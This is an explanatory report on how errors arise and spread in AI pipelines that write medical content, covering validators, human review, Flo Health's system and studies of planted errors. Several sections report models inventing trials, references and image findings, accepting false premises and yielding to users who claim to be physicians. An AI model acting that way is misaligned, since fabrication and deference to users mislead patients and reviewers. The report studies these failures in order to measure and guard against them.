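# Semi-automated AI pipelines for medical content: how errors pass through generation and validation

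## What a semi-automated medical content pipeline is

A semi-automated medical content pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps that turns medical sources into published text, with AI models doing some steps and people doing the others. Usually, one model, the generator, writes a draft, and a validator either accepts it or flags problems. The validator may be a second model or the same one with different instructions. A person must then approve the text before it moves on, a step called the human gate. A hand-off is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input.

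The generator and validator are normally both large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the model continues from it one word or part of a word at a time. It can produce fluent prose on almost any medical subject, even when a detail such as a dose is wrong. A hallucination is a confident statement with no basis in fact or in any source. Training also stops at some date, so a model cannot draw on a guideline published later unless someone supplies the text.

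### What people make this way

One large use is writing leaflets and web articles for patients. *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 studies of such material, spanning more than 30 diseases. In most of them, researchers gave each model a single prompt and graded the output, so they tested only the generation step of a pipeline. All 30 included a ChatGPT model, often GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models of December 2026. The NHS advice in *How can I use generative AI tools to create patient information leaflets?* adds two checks, requiring staff to compare the output with the source documents and show it to subject experts.

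Educators use the same models for teaching cases and exam questions. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies, 28 of which produced multiple-choice questions built on a patient case. In 59 studies, the model worked from the prompt alone, with no textbook, guideline or earlier case. Expert review was used in 56 studies, and five had the model refine its own output. Typically, then, the model writes a draft and an expert reviews it, with no step in between. Pipelines in working use can have more steps. According to NHS England's *Use of artificial intelligence in digital learning resources* (2026), its content team uses AI to write assessment questions, compare each version of a content plan with the learning objectives and flag contradictions. Subject experts and content leads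 approve everything the AI generates.

Guideline bodies are more cautious. *AI in Guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), summarises a 2026 workshop of about 70 of the country's guideline developers, researchers and partner organisations. Participants recognised that AI already does some of the high-volume, repetitive work, but they wanted to keep it to structured tasks, such as summarising and helping to screen studies, and to treat its output as a draft that needs full verification and sign-off.

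A less familiar kind of medical content is the scientific response document, a short, referenced summary in which a drug company answers a health professional's unsolicited question about a medicine. *Creation of Scientific Response Documents for Addressing Product Medical Information Inquiries*, by Lau, Bisht and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 16 companies, in which medical information departments wrote an average of 614 new documents a year and updated 1,352. Paraphrasing studies took the most time, followed by checking the paraphrase against the original. The paper's experimental pipeline used a classifier to pick out key sentences, one model to summarise them and GPT-3, now very old, to paraphrase the summary in several versions for human reviewers to rank. Staff edited the output of every step by hand so that the next step had clean input. A newer design from AWS, Amazon's cloud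 computing business, has several AI agents check a document in parallel against the scientific literature, style guides, regulatory codes and pre-approved claims, with human review only at the end.

### One article, from sources to update

Suppose a publisher wants an article for patients on vitamin D in pregnancy. An editor or medical lead first chooses a collection of trusted documents on the topic. The usual sources are guidelines and literature databases, which were the most common in the studies that *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing* reviewed. Many systems also used institutional resources and existing patient leaflets. An outdated leaflet in the collection introduces an error at the start, because every later stage will treat the leaflet as evidence.

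The next stage finds the relevant passages. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard technique for giving a model material from outside its training. In its common form, software splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the query the same way, then adds the chunks with the closest embeddings to the generator's prompt. An algorithm normally makes this selection, and it can choose poorly. In *MedTutor* (2026), which describes a pipeline for radiology teaching material, three radiologists scored the system on 50 clinical cases. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave its search queries an average of 3.73 but the papers it retrieved only 2.88. AI models used as judges gave the same papers 4.20. Retrieval does not make the text reliable by itself, as *Design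 and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* also stresses, because the result depends on what the collection contains and how the software splits it.

In the third stage, drafting, the generator receives the passages, a template, and instructions on length and audience, and returns an article. The generator selects the wording and, less visibly, what to leave out.

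A first draft is often too hard for its readers, so a model then rewrites it in simpler language. The US National Institutes of Health recommend a sixth-grade reading level for medical information, roughly that of a 12-year-old, and Li and colleagues found only three results in their review that reached it. Rewriting can change every sentence, including the correct ones. For example, if the guideline recommends 10 micrograms a day and the model changes this to 10 milligrams, the dose in the article is a thousand times too high.

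The validator then reads the draft. Its prompt normally contains the draft, a rubric (the list of rules or qualities to judge by) and the required answer format, and sometimes the source. In AWS's *Scaling medical content review at Flo Health using Amazon Bedrock (Part 1)* (2026), the model receives the article section by section with a set of rules, such as a requirement that the title be medically accurate. It returns each section unchanged, with a 1 if the section follows the rules and a 0 if it does not. For every 0, it names the broken rule and gives a reason. The developers got more consistent results from checking sections separately than from judging the whole article at once. For closer checking, the system can make a separate call to the model for each rule.

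Other validators give scores. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare (many papers call validators "LLM judges"), describes one that graded summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The review reports that the validator took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. This speed is the main reason for using validators. Expert review remains the standard, but *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out that it cannot keep up with the volume of text that models produce.

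If the prompt includes the guideline, a validator can compare "10 milligrams" with the recommended dose. This is a source-grounded check, which compares a statement with a document, database or rule outside the model. Without the guideline or a rule that gives the dose, the validator can rely only on what it learned in training.

At the human review stage, a medical expert or editor receives the text, ideally with the validator's flags and links to the sources, and approves it, corrects it or sends it back. Reviewers miss errors too, but this is where someone decides whether to publish. The approved text then goes live, often with references, the reviewer's name and a date.

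The last stage begins at publication and has no fixed end. When a guideline changes, someone has to notice, and the article goes back through the earlier steps. The source collection has to change too, as do the validator's rules, since otherwise the validator will flag the corrected sentence and pass the outdated one.

### How to count the errors

Errors in medical text are either errors of commission or errors of omission. An error of commission is a false or unsupported statement, such as a vitamin D dose given in milligrams instead of micrograms. An error of omission leaves out something the reader needs, such as a warning to count the vitamin D already in a multivitamin.

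To illustrate the measures for checks, suppose the draft contains 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and the validator judges each one.

| | Validator flags it | Validator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Right statements | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

A false acceptance is a wrong statement that the check passes. The check passes three of the 10 wrong statements, so the false acceptance rate is 30%. A false alarm is a right statement that the check flags. The check flags 9 of the 90 right statements, so the false alarm rate is 10%. More than half of the 16 flags on the reviewer's screen are still mistaken, because right statements are so much more common than wrong ones.

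The reviewer corrects the seven errors that the validator flagged and notices one of the three it missed, so two errors reach the reader. The escape rate, the share of errors in the draft that reach publication, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. It is easy to confuse with the share of published statements that are wrong, which is 2%.

The table has no row for omissions because a sentence-by-sentence check can't flag a warning that isn't there. Finding a missing warning requires a list of what the article should contain. If this draft also lacked two necessary warnings and nobody noticed, four of 12 errors would escape and the true escape rate would be 33%, but a study that counted only errors in statements would still report 20%.

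### Flo Health's system

Flo Health, which makes a women's health app of the same name, has described its pipeline in more detail than most publishers. The company produces thousands of medical articles a year. Before it adopted the pipeline, its medical experts spent an average of seven working days on each article, checking facts and references against a 10-point list.

The company first built a trial system with AWS. Besides the section-by-section validator, the trial had a component that extracted rules from guideline documents, ranked them by priority and let users edit them. A second model step rewrote only the paragraphs that the validator had flagged. AWS suggested the larger Claude models, Sonnet or Opus, for reviewing and rewriting. In January 2026 AWS reported 80% accuracy and more than 90% recall in finding content that needed an update. Recall is the share of such content that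 the system caught, so the false acceptance rate was under 10%. If both figures come from the same test items, the false alarm rate must have been above 20%, since accuracy would otherwise have been higher than 80%. AWS called the results preliminary and did not give the number of items or the raw counts.

Flo's engineers then rebuilt the system for daily use. Lekh, Zinchuk and colleagues, in *Scaling medical content review at Flo Health with Amazon Bedrock*, a 2026 post for AWS, explain that they replaced the single large prompt with a set of validators, which they call AI Judges. One checks medical accuracy, another legal compliance, another brand style, and there are more. Each has its own prompt, its own examples for testing and whichever model suits the risk, so the team can improve one without upsetting the rest. They found that examples of good and bad text worked better than an ever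 longer list of rules, some of which had begun to conflict. (This is not universal. In the study of patient-record summaries that *Artificial Authority* describes, adding several examples made GPT-4o a worse judge.)

A model uses the validators' comments to propose new wording. Editors and medical experts see the proposals, with the changes highlighted, in the program where they already manage the company's content. They decide line by line whether to accept the new text, edit it or keep the original. The system also drafts new material from retrieved guidelines and medical sources, stores the list of sources beside the text, and validates the draft before any person sees it. If validation finds a problem, the system automatically reprocesses the draft. The drafts that staff see have therefore already passed validation, and most of the errors left in them are ones the validator cannot detect.

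People make the final decision. According to Flo Health's *Editorial process and standards*, experts from its medical board or a trusted organisation review every piece before it goes live, the legal team also reviews it, and the board recertifies it when new information leads to changes.

Lekh and colleagues report that average review time per piece fell by 60% and that output tripled without a larger medical team. These are the company's own figures, and they measure speed. Two other figures are closer to measuring quality. After the team began turning each expert correction into a rule or example for the system, routine compliance corrections fell by 80% and repeated errors by more than 70%. But these figures still describe only the review process, where corrections can become rarer either because drafts improve or because reviewers trust the tool and check less carefully. The figures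 don't distinguish between these causes.

The engineers don't report how many errors published articles contained before or after output tripled. At three times the output, errors per article would have to fall by two thirds to keep the total number reaching readers the same. The team is now exploring a confidence score that would be used to give some content a faster human review and riskier content a closer one.

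## How errors enter the draft

A draft can contain errors because the generator received faulty input, mishandled it, or left something out. Which check will work depends on the error's origin. Comparing a sentence with its source exposes a dose that the generator changed, but a dose that was already wrong in the source will pass the same check.

Suppose the article on vitamin D in pregnancy is for readers in the UK, where the recommended dose is 10 micrograms a day. It could go wrong in at least eight ways.

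| Origin of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated source | The collection still holds a leaflet with an old dose, and the draft repeats it |
| Failed retrieval | The search returns a passage on treating severe deficiency, and the generator uses that much higher dose |
| Wrong data from a right source | The guideline gives 10 micrograms, the draft 100 |
| Two studies merged into one | The draft names one real trial but gives the result of another |
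| Invented study | The draft cites a trial that nobody ran |
| Overstated evidence | A small trial hinted at a lower risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy), and the draft states that vitamin D prevents it |
| Rules from another country | The draft gives 15 micrograms, the US recommendation |
| Omission | The draft suggests supplements without warning that cod liver oil contains too much vitamin A for pregnancy |

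The categories overlap in practice. A model that retrieves nothing useful may go on to invent a study, for instance.

### False material in the input

Some errors exist before the generator writes the draft. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT could then suggest bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

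A publisher that chooses its own sources will keep out most such fakes, but a false sentence in an otherwise sound document is harder to exclude. For a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. In one example, cited in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk". The researchers tested 20 models on several kinds of text. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases overall, and in almost 47% when it appeared in a discharge summary.

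An earlier experiment tested how models respond to a single false detail in the prompt. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* lists two of these inventions, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The team counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented item. Failure rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82%. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Turning off the randomness in the models' choice of words made no significant difference.

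*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, which accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, a worse result than GPT-4o's. Adding one cautionary prompt reduced the figure to 7.67%, so GPT-5 could apparently detect most of the false details when warned. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) argues that models can put being helpful ahead of being accurate and so comply with requests based on false premises, which may explain why GPT-5 accepted so many of the details without a warning.

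Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, ran a similar test in orthodontics in May and June 2026. They put 100 questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without retrieval. Forty-five of the questions referred to something that does not exist, such as an invented brace system or measurement index. Of the answers to these questions, 26.7% contained a serious error, meaning one that could change a patient's treatment, compared with 1.8% for the other questions. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which counted the most common serious error, describing a treatment protocol that does not exist, only when the question had a false premise. Serious errors appeared in 29.0% of answers when the invented item was the subject of the question and in 24.8% when it was buried among real details. This comparison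 is more useful to publishers, because a false detail in a source document would normally be buried among real ones.

Some false inputs are less dangerous. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They paired 500 medical questions with false claims that contradicted the known answers. When the claim was part of the opening question, the models adopted it only 2.5% of the time. Citing several invented sources for the claim raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. Putting the right answer in the model's instructions, much as successful retrieval would, cut the rate from 3.7% to 1.3%.

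These rates are much lower than Omar's. The experiments differ in models and scoring, but the most likely reason is that Ping and colleagues' claims contradicted facts a model had probably learned, whereas nothing in its training contradicts "serum neurostatin". If so, false details about new drugs and recent trials are the most likely to get into a draft, because training data contains the least about them.

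Ping and colleagues also found that an error can enter after the model has answered correctly. When the user then objected and asserted a false claim, the models accepted it 7.0% of the time. The odds of their accepting it were 2.6 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. A medical editor who mistakenly queries a correct sentence may therefore get a wrong one back.

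### Missing material

Retrieval can also return too little. When a point has no source, models often write it anyway instead of looking for one. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which the medical questions depended on images missing from the prompts. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, using assumptions based on the patient's demographic group. Futurism's *AI Fata Morgana* reports another experiment in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described images they had never received.

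A missing guideline passage is similar to a missing scan, though not quite the same, and neither test involved a text pipeline. In both cases, the prompt is written as if the evidence were there, and the model supplies something typical in its place. In the vitamin D article, that could be the dose most common in its training data.

### The Onkopedia study

The fullest test on published medical text comes from Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the haematology and oncology societies of the German-speaking countries. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments run there in 2025, in which models drafted an update to a guideline, looked up data from individual studies, and searched finished guidelines for errors.

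The drafting experiment used the guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare and aggressive blood cancers. In August 2025 the researchers gave the 2021 version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, both with web search, and asked for updates based on evidence published since. The human committee's revision was still confidential. When Onkopedia published it in October, the researchers identified 30 substantive changes. With partial matches counted as half, o4-mini-high had predicted 40% of them and Gemini 36.7%. A third clinician, who did not know which model had written which text, gave them 38.3% and 35% respectively.

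The models missed all four changes on radiotherapy and nearly all of those on diagnosis, including a new role for PET/CT scans in staging. Some of these omissions may have started as failed retrieval. Of the 26 new publications cited in the committee's revision, o4-mini-high cited three and Gemini one. About a fifth of each model's references were news reports. The small overlap in references suggests that the models often didn't find what was available, although Knauer and colleagues think that retrieval was not the bottleneck, since the trial data were public and the models could search the web.

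The text the models did write contained 98 errors, 62 from o4-mini-high and 36 from Gemini. The o4-mini-high model gave wrong study data in 15 places and cited 12 studies that do not exist.

The researchers counted what they call chimeras as wrong-data errors. In a chimera, the results of one real trial appear under the name of another. For example, ECHELON-2 and VALENTINE-PTCL01 are both real trials in this disease, and a draft that attributed ECHELON-2's five-year survival figures to VALENTINE-PTCL01 would contain a chimera. A quick search would not expose the error, because the trial and the figures both exist.

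Both models overstated evidence, often describing modest effects as practice-changing. For instance, they predicted that a newer combination containing the drug brentuximab vedotin would replace the standard chemotherapy, whereas the committee preferred to keep alternatives open. They also relied on drug approvals from other countries. In a text for German-speaking doctors, they presented belinostat and pralatrexate, approved in the US, and darinaparsin, approved in Japan, as the current standard of care.

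One error came from a published paper that had printed an invalid trial registration number, NCT0308190, which the models copied into their text. NCT numbers have eight digits after the letters and this one has seven, so a simple format check would have caught it.

The second experiment tested whether the models could report the facts of a single study correctly. The researchers supplied only the names of 80 landmark cancer studies and asked for ten items on each, such as the number of participants and the main result. With web search, o4-mini-high scored 99.2%. Gemini scored 94.8% with search and 82.3% without it, and two small open-weight models scored below 20%.

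In its guideline draft, o4-mini-high reported only 16 of 26 endpoints correctly. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, such as survival without progression of the disease. The model got 11 of 13 right in the first half of the document (84.6%) and 5 of 13 in the second half (38.5%). Gemini got 20 of 23 right overall. Knauer and colleagues call the decline "attention dilution" but leave its cause open.

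The contrast is less stark than it looks. The lookup test used well-known studies, included easy items such as the journal's name and gave half marks for near misses, whereas an endpoint in the draft had to be exactly right. Six endpoints account for the fall between the two halves, and the later sections may have covered harder topics. Even so, accuracy on one study at a time is a poor guide to accuracy in a long text that combines many. Drafting in short sections would be a sensible precaution, although the study did not test it.

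In the third experiment, in December 2025, Gemini read 28 guidelines that Onkopedia had updated that year and listed suspected errors, then o4-mini-high checked and filtered the list. The researchers verified the flagged errors by hand. They confirmed a median of 16.5 errors of language and form per guideline, including misspelt names of chemotherapy protocols, and found errors of content in most of the guidelines. None of the errors was immediately life-threatening. The more serious ones included a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which sorts patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia by risk. The mistake could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and changed the first treatment. Another guideline described a maintenance therapy as off-label when regulators had since approved that use. Running the models cost less than 50 US cents per document, and checking their flags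 took 10 to 15 minutes.

These guidelines had already been through human review, and they are the kind of document a publisher would put in its source collection. A generator that faithfully followed the faulty Sokal formula would have spread the error.

The researchers do not know how many errors the two models missed, because they did not reread all 28 guidelines to make a full list. The filtering step may have added to the missed errors, since o4-mini-high could have removed a real error from Gemini's list. The instructions also matter, because the models had copied the invalid trial number while writing, when they had not been asked to look for errors.

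### How often errors occur in clinical notes

One guideline cannot give a general error rate. The largest manual count of errors comes from a different task, writing up medical consultations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) covers 450 notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote in 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and looked for relevant statements the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

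Asgari and colleagues sort hallucinations into four types. In fabrications (43%), the draft includes something that nobody mentioned. In negations (30%), it denies a clinically relevant fact, such as by recording no allergies when the patient has just described one. In contextual errors (17%), it mixes unrelated topics, and in causality errors (10%), it gives a cause that the transcript does not support. The researchers sort omissions by what is missing: the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and family history), or the explanations and plan.

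| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

The paper emphasises that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A reviewer would also face about four errors per note, which is more than the percentages suggest.

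Error rates depended heavily on the set-up. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to none over successive versions of one prompt. When the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, it produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with four and 24 when it wrote the note directly. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's own product. The transcripts came from mock consultations.

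More recent hospital results are less reassuring, though they come from a much smaller sample. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the same categories to 11 AI-drafted summaries at a Japanese hospital. Nine contained at least one error. There were 19 hallucinations, 10 errors of major importance and one omission. The vendor does not disclose the underlying model. The low omission count may partly reflect the method, because comparing a summary with the patient's records statement by statement tends to miss omissions.

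*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, from February 2026, also found more errors of commission than of omission, with 36 against 10 in 2,160 data items. The system recorded medication histories from video, and its mistakes are clear examples of how wrong data can come from a correct source. It recorded a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg, confused one combination drug with another, and listed a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

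For newer models, the best evidence on omissions comes from simulated consultations. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model playing the doctor proposed sertraline, an antidepressant, to a patient who took ibuprofen. The model didn't warn that the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the gut, and it stated that there were no major interactions. The team turned such mistakes into test questions, had medical experts confirm 211 of them, and gave them to 12 models. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 53% correct, and GPT-4o scored 15%. The team had selected questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, so the scores don't reflect everyday error rates, but they do suggest that newer models leave out fewer warnings. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and none of the experiments here covers the leading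 models of December 2026.

### Why the wording gives no warning

A language model generates false sentences the same way it generates true ones, by predicting words. Descriptions of real trials include acronyms, patient numbers and survival figures, so the model includes them when it invents a trial. A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether its content came from a retrieved guideline, the model's training data or neither.

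In Allaf and Ozcan's experiment, the software could not verify any of the citations in 69 answers. Allaf and Ozcan checked all 143 digital object identifiers (DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers give to papers) in those answers, and none existed. A false reference looks complete if it has a plausible author, journal and DOI, so an editor has to look it up to discover the error.

Models would help reviewers by expressing doubt where they are likely to be wrong. On questions with a false premise, Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42.2% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in only 8.9%. Hedged answers contained incorrect numbers about as often as unhedged ones, in one of 57 answers compared with six of 443, excluding two cases that the scoring rules would have biased. Seven errors are too few to establish whether hedging signals an error, but they give reviewers no reason to trust the unhedged answers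 more.

Models often make a false claim more believable by adding a causal explanation and scientific-sounding language, as *Generative AI and health misinformation* (October 2026) points out. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) argues that readers take the clinical language itself as a sign of credibility. A false sentence may therefore reach the next stage with a more convincing explanation than the true sentence beside it.

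In human writing, a clumsy paragraph, a gap or a note in the margin may show an editor where the author was unsure. A model's draft has few such clues, and a later rewrite for readability can remove any that remain. A reviewer who is short of time therefore can't rely on style to decide which sentences to check. For example, "160 mg" reads just as well as "145 mg", so the reviewer needs the medicine's label to tell which is right.

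## How errors change as text is handed from stage to stage

A wrong dose is easiest to catch while it is still a number that someone can look up. The error becomes harder to trace with each later stage, as the pipeline calculates with the number, turns the result into advice and then shortens the advice.

Suppose a publisher is preparing an article about a children's medicine (the medicine and figures are invented). The guideline gives a dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, but the model that extracts the facts writes 15 mg. An adult tablet contains 300 mg.

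| Stage | Text passed on | What a checker needs to notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 15 mg per kg | The guideline |
| Calculation | 300 mg for a child of 20 kg | The guideline and the child's weight, to redo the sum and get 200 mg |
| Advice | A five-year-old can take one adult tablet | All of the above, plus the tablet's strength and the weight that the writer assumed |
| Summary | Children who have started school can take adult tablets | All of the above, plus the ages and the number of tablets that the sentence is meant to cover |

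A checker that sees only the previous stage's output has little reason to object, because 15 times 20 is 300, 300 mg is one tablet, and five-year-olds are school-age. Software that compares numbers with the guideline would catch the error in the first row but would have nothing to compare in the last. The summary is also more dangerous than the advice because it no longer limits the child to one tablet.

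The calculation step can introduce new errors. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a model wrote 25 hospital summaries in German and got the patient's age wrong in a third of them, although it had the dates of birth and discharge. The researchers suggest calculating the age beforehand with ordinary software. The same approach would suit dose calculations.

### Planted errors in financial reports

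Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how errors change along a pipeline of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviewed it for internal consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text.

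Right after the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to sources, and a simple number-matching program compared the figures with the correct ones.

| Stage | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the matcher | Found by either |
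|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| 2. Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| 3. Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| 4. Review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first hand-off, where raw figures became calculations. It hardly changed at the last hand-off, because the reviewing agent made few edits. Both detectors missed 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final reports.

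Some of those 82 may no longer have been in the text. The percentages at every stage are shares of all 346 errors, so a wrong figure that the writing agent left out seems to count as undetected. The fall in detection therefore includes both errors that became harder to see and errors that disappeared.

A second experiment tested whether other models, also working without sources, could do better than GPT-4o at the first stage. Detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models detected wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be 15% too high and still look plausible. The invented dose also looks plausible, because 15 mg per kg is a normal dose for some other medicines.

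For the third experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied where the matcher ran.

| | No checks | Check at the end only | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The hand-off checks flagged 266 errors and raised one false alarm. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent failed to use the corrected value, which left a gap in the report. These gaps help explain the lower quality score, because the scorer assessed only internal consistency and could rate a fluent report with a false figure above an accurate one with a gap.

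### Does timing matter more than method?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their third experiment can't establish this, because the hand-off checks passed corrections to the next agent, whereas the end check could only flag errors in a finished report. The end check could not have lowered error survival, so the 2.3-point gap between the end check and no checks is probably due to chance. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction, as Flo Health's system does.

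The paper also claims that almost 90% of errors are unrecoverable by the last hand-off, because the third check flagged only 10.7% of the 346 errors. By then, however, the planted figures remained in only 24.6% of cases. If all the errors it flagged were among those, the third check caught about 43% of what was left. In the first experiment, where no check had removed anything, the matcher still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage. The comparison is rough because the two pipelines used different models, but this result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim.

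The same problem affects the paper's formula for survival. In a pipeline of *n* agents there are *n* − 1 hand-offs, and the formula multiplies the share of errors that escapes the check at each one:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

For the four agents, the formula predicts that 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, of errors survive, compared with the 16.2% measured. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that the agents had rounded or reformatted, which the matcher could miss. But the paper also calculates each *s* as a share of all 346 errors, while the formula requires a share of the errors that reached that check. The first check flagged 261 errors, and the second and third together added only five. So 80 errors, or 23.1%, passed all three checks unflagged, more than twice the share the formula predicts. Measured survival was lower because some of those 80 errors dropped out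 of the text on their own.

*Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking hand-offs, treats multiplying probabilities across stages as useful only for intuition, because later agents build on earlier output and their failures are not independent. Repeated checks of the same kind also tend to miss the same errors.

Timing and method matter about equally on the figures from the first experiment, which allows a better comparison of the two. Moving the check from the last stage to the first raised detection by 21.1 points for GPT-4o and 24.8 for the matcher. Replacing GPT-4o with the matcher raised detection by 19.9 points at the first stage and 16.2 at the last.

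The case for an early check survives these objections. Straight after extraction, a check has to compare only one number with one source, and the later stages can still use the correction. It is less clear that one early check is enough. The paper recommends spending on the first hand-off before the others, but no experiment used that check alone. Although it flagged 75.4% of the errors, the wrong figures were still present in 70.2% of cases after the second agent had done its work. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check and the writing stage. (Without any checks, it fell from 92.2% to 65.9% over the same two stages.)

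All these numbers come from finance, where a figure is plainly right or wrong, and from fairly large planted errors. GPT-4o-mini, which ran the first pipeline, and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both small and old by the standards of December 2026. *OrchestraBench* (2026) provides some evidence from newer models. It planted errors at the first stage of pipelines built on Claude models, with three to seven stages. Three of the five kinds of error, including conflicting outputs, corrupted every later stage. Errors from a failed software tool did not spread, because the model redid the calculation itself. A newer model may therefore correct a result it can recompute but still accept a false statement it cannot check.

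### What happens to medical text

The closest medical counterpart is a two-stage pipeline from the health technology company Verily. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, had GPT-4o extract facts from patients' conversations with a wellness coach and then compare them with the patients' health records. They used 243 scenarios in which a patient said something that conflicted with the record or was missing from it. The comparison stage detected 84.4% of these discrepancies when it received a correct list of facts, and 70.8% when it received the facts that the first stage had extracted.

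The extracted facts were rarely false, scoring 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness, but they lacked detail. In ten cases, the pipeline missed a discrepancy that mattered for safety because the extraction had lost a clinical detail. For example, it merged a statement about taking a medicine into a general note on lifestyle and dropped the drug's name. A check for false statements would have passed that note. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o, falling from 73.3% to 56.4%. The health records and the 243 scenarios were synthetic, so rates in real use could differ.

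False statements can also pass from one model to the next in medical text. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this with the records of 300 hospital patients. One model added a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an open possibility, and a second model, Gemma 4 26B, then summarised the hospital stay. The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

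Most of the planted diagnoses disappeared, as did many of the planted financial figures, because summaries leave out errors along with other details. The diagnoses that remained were nearly always presented as possibilities, and standard measures of summary quality did not detectably change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

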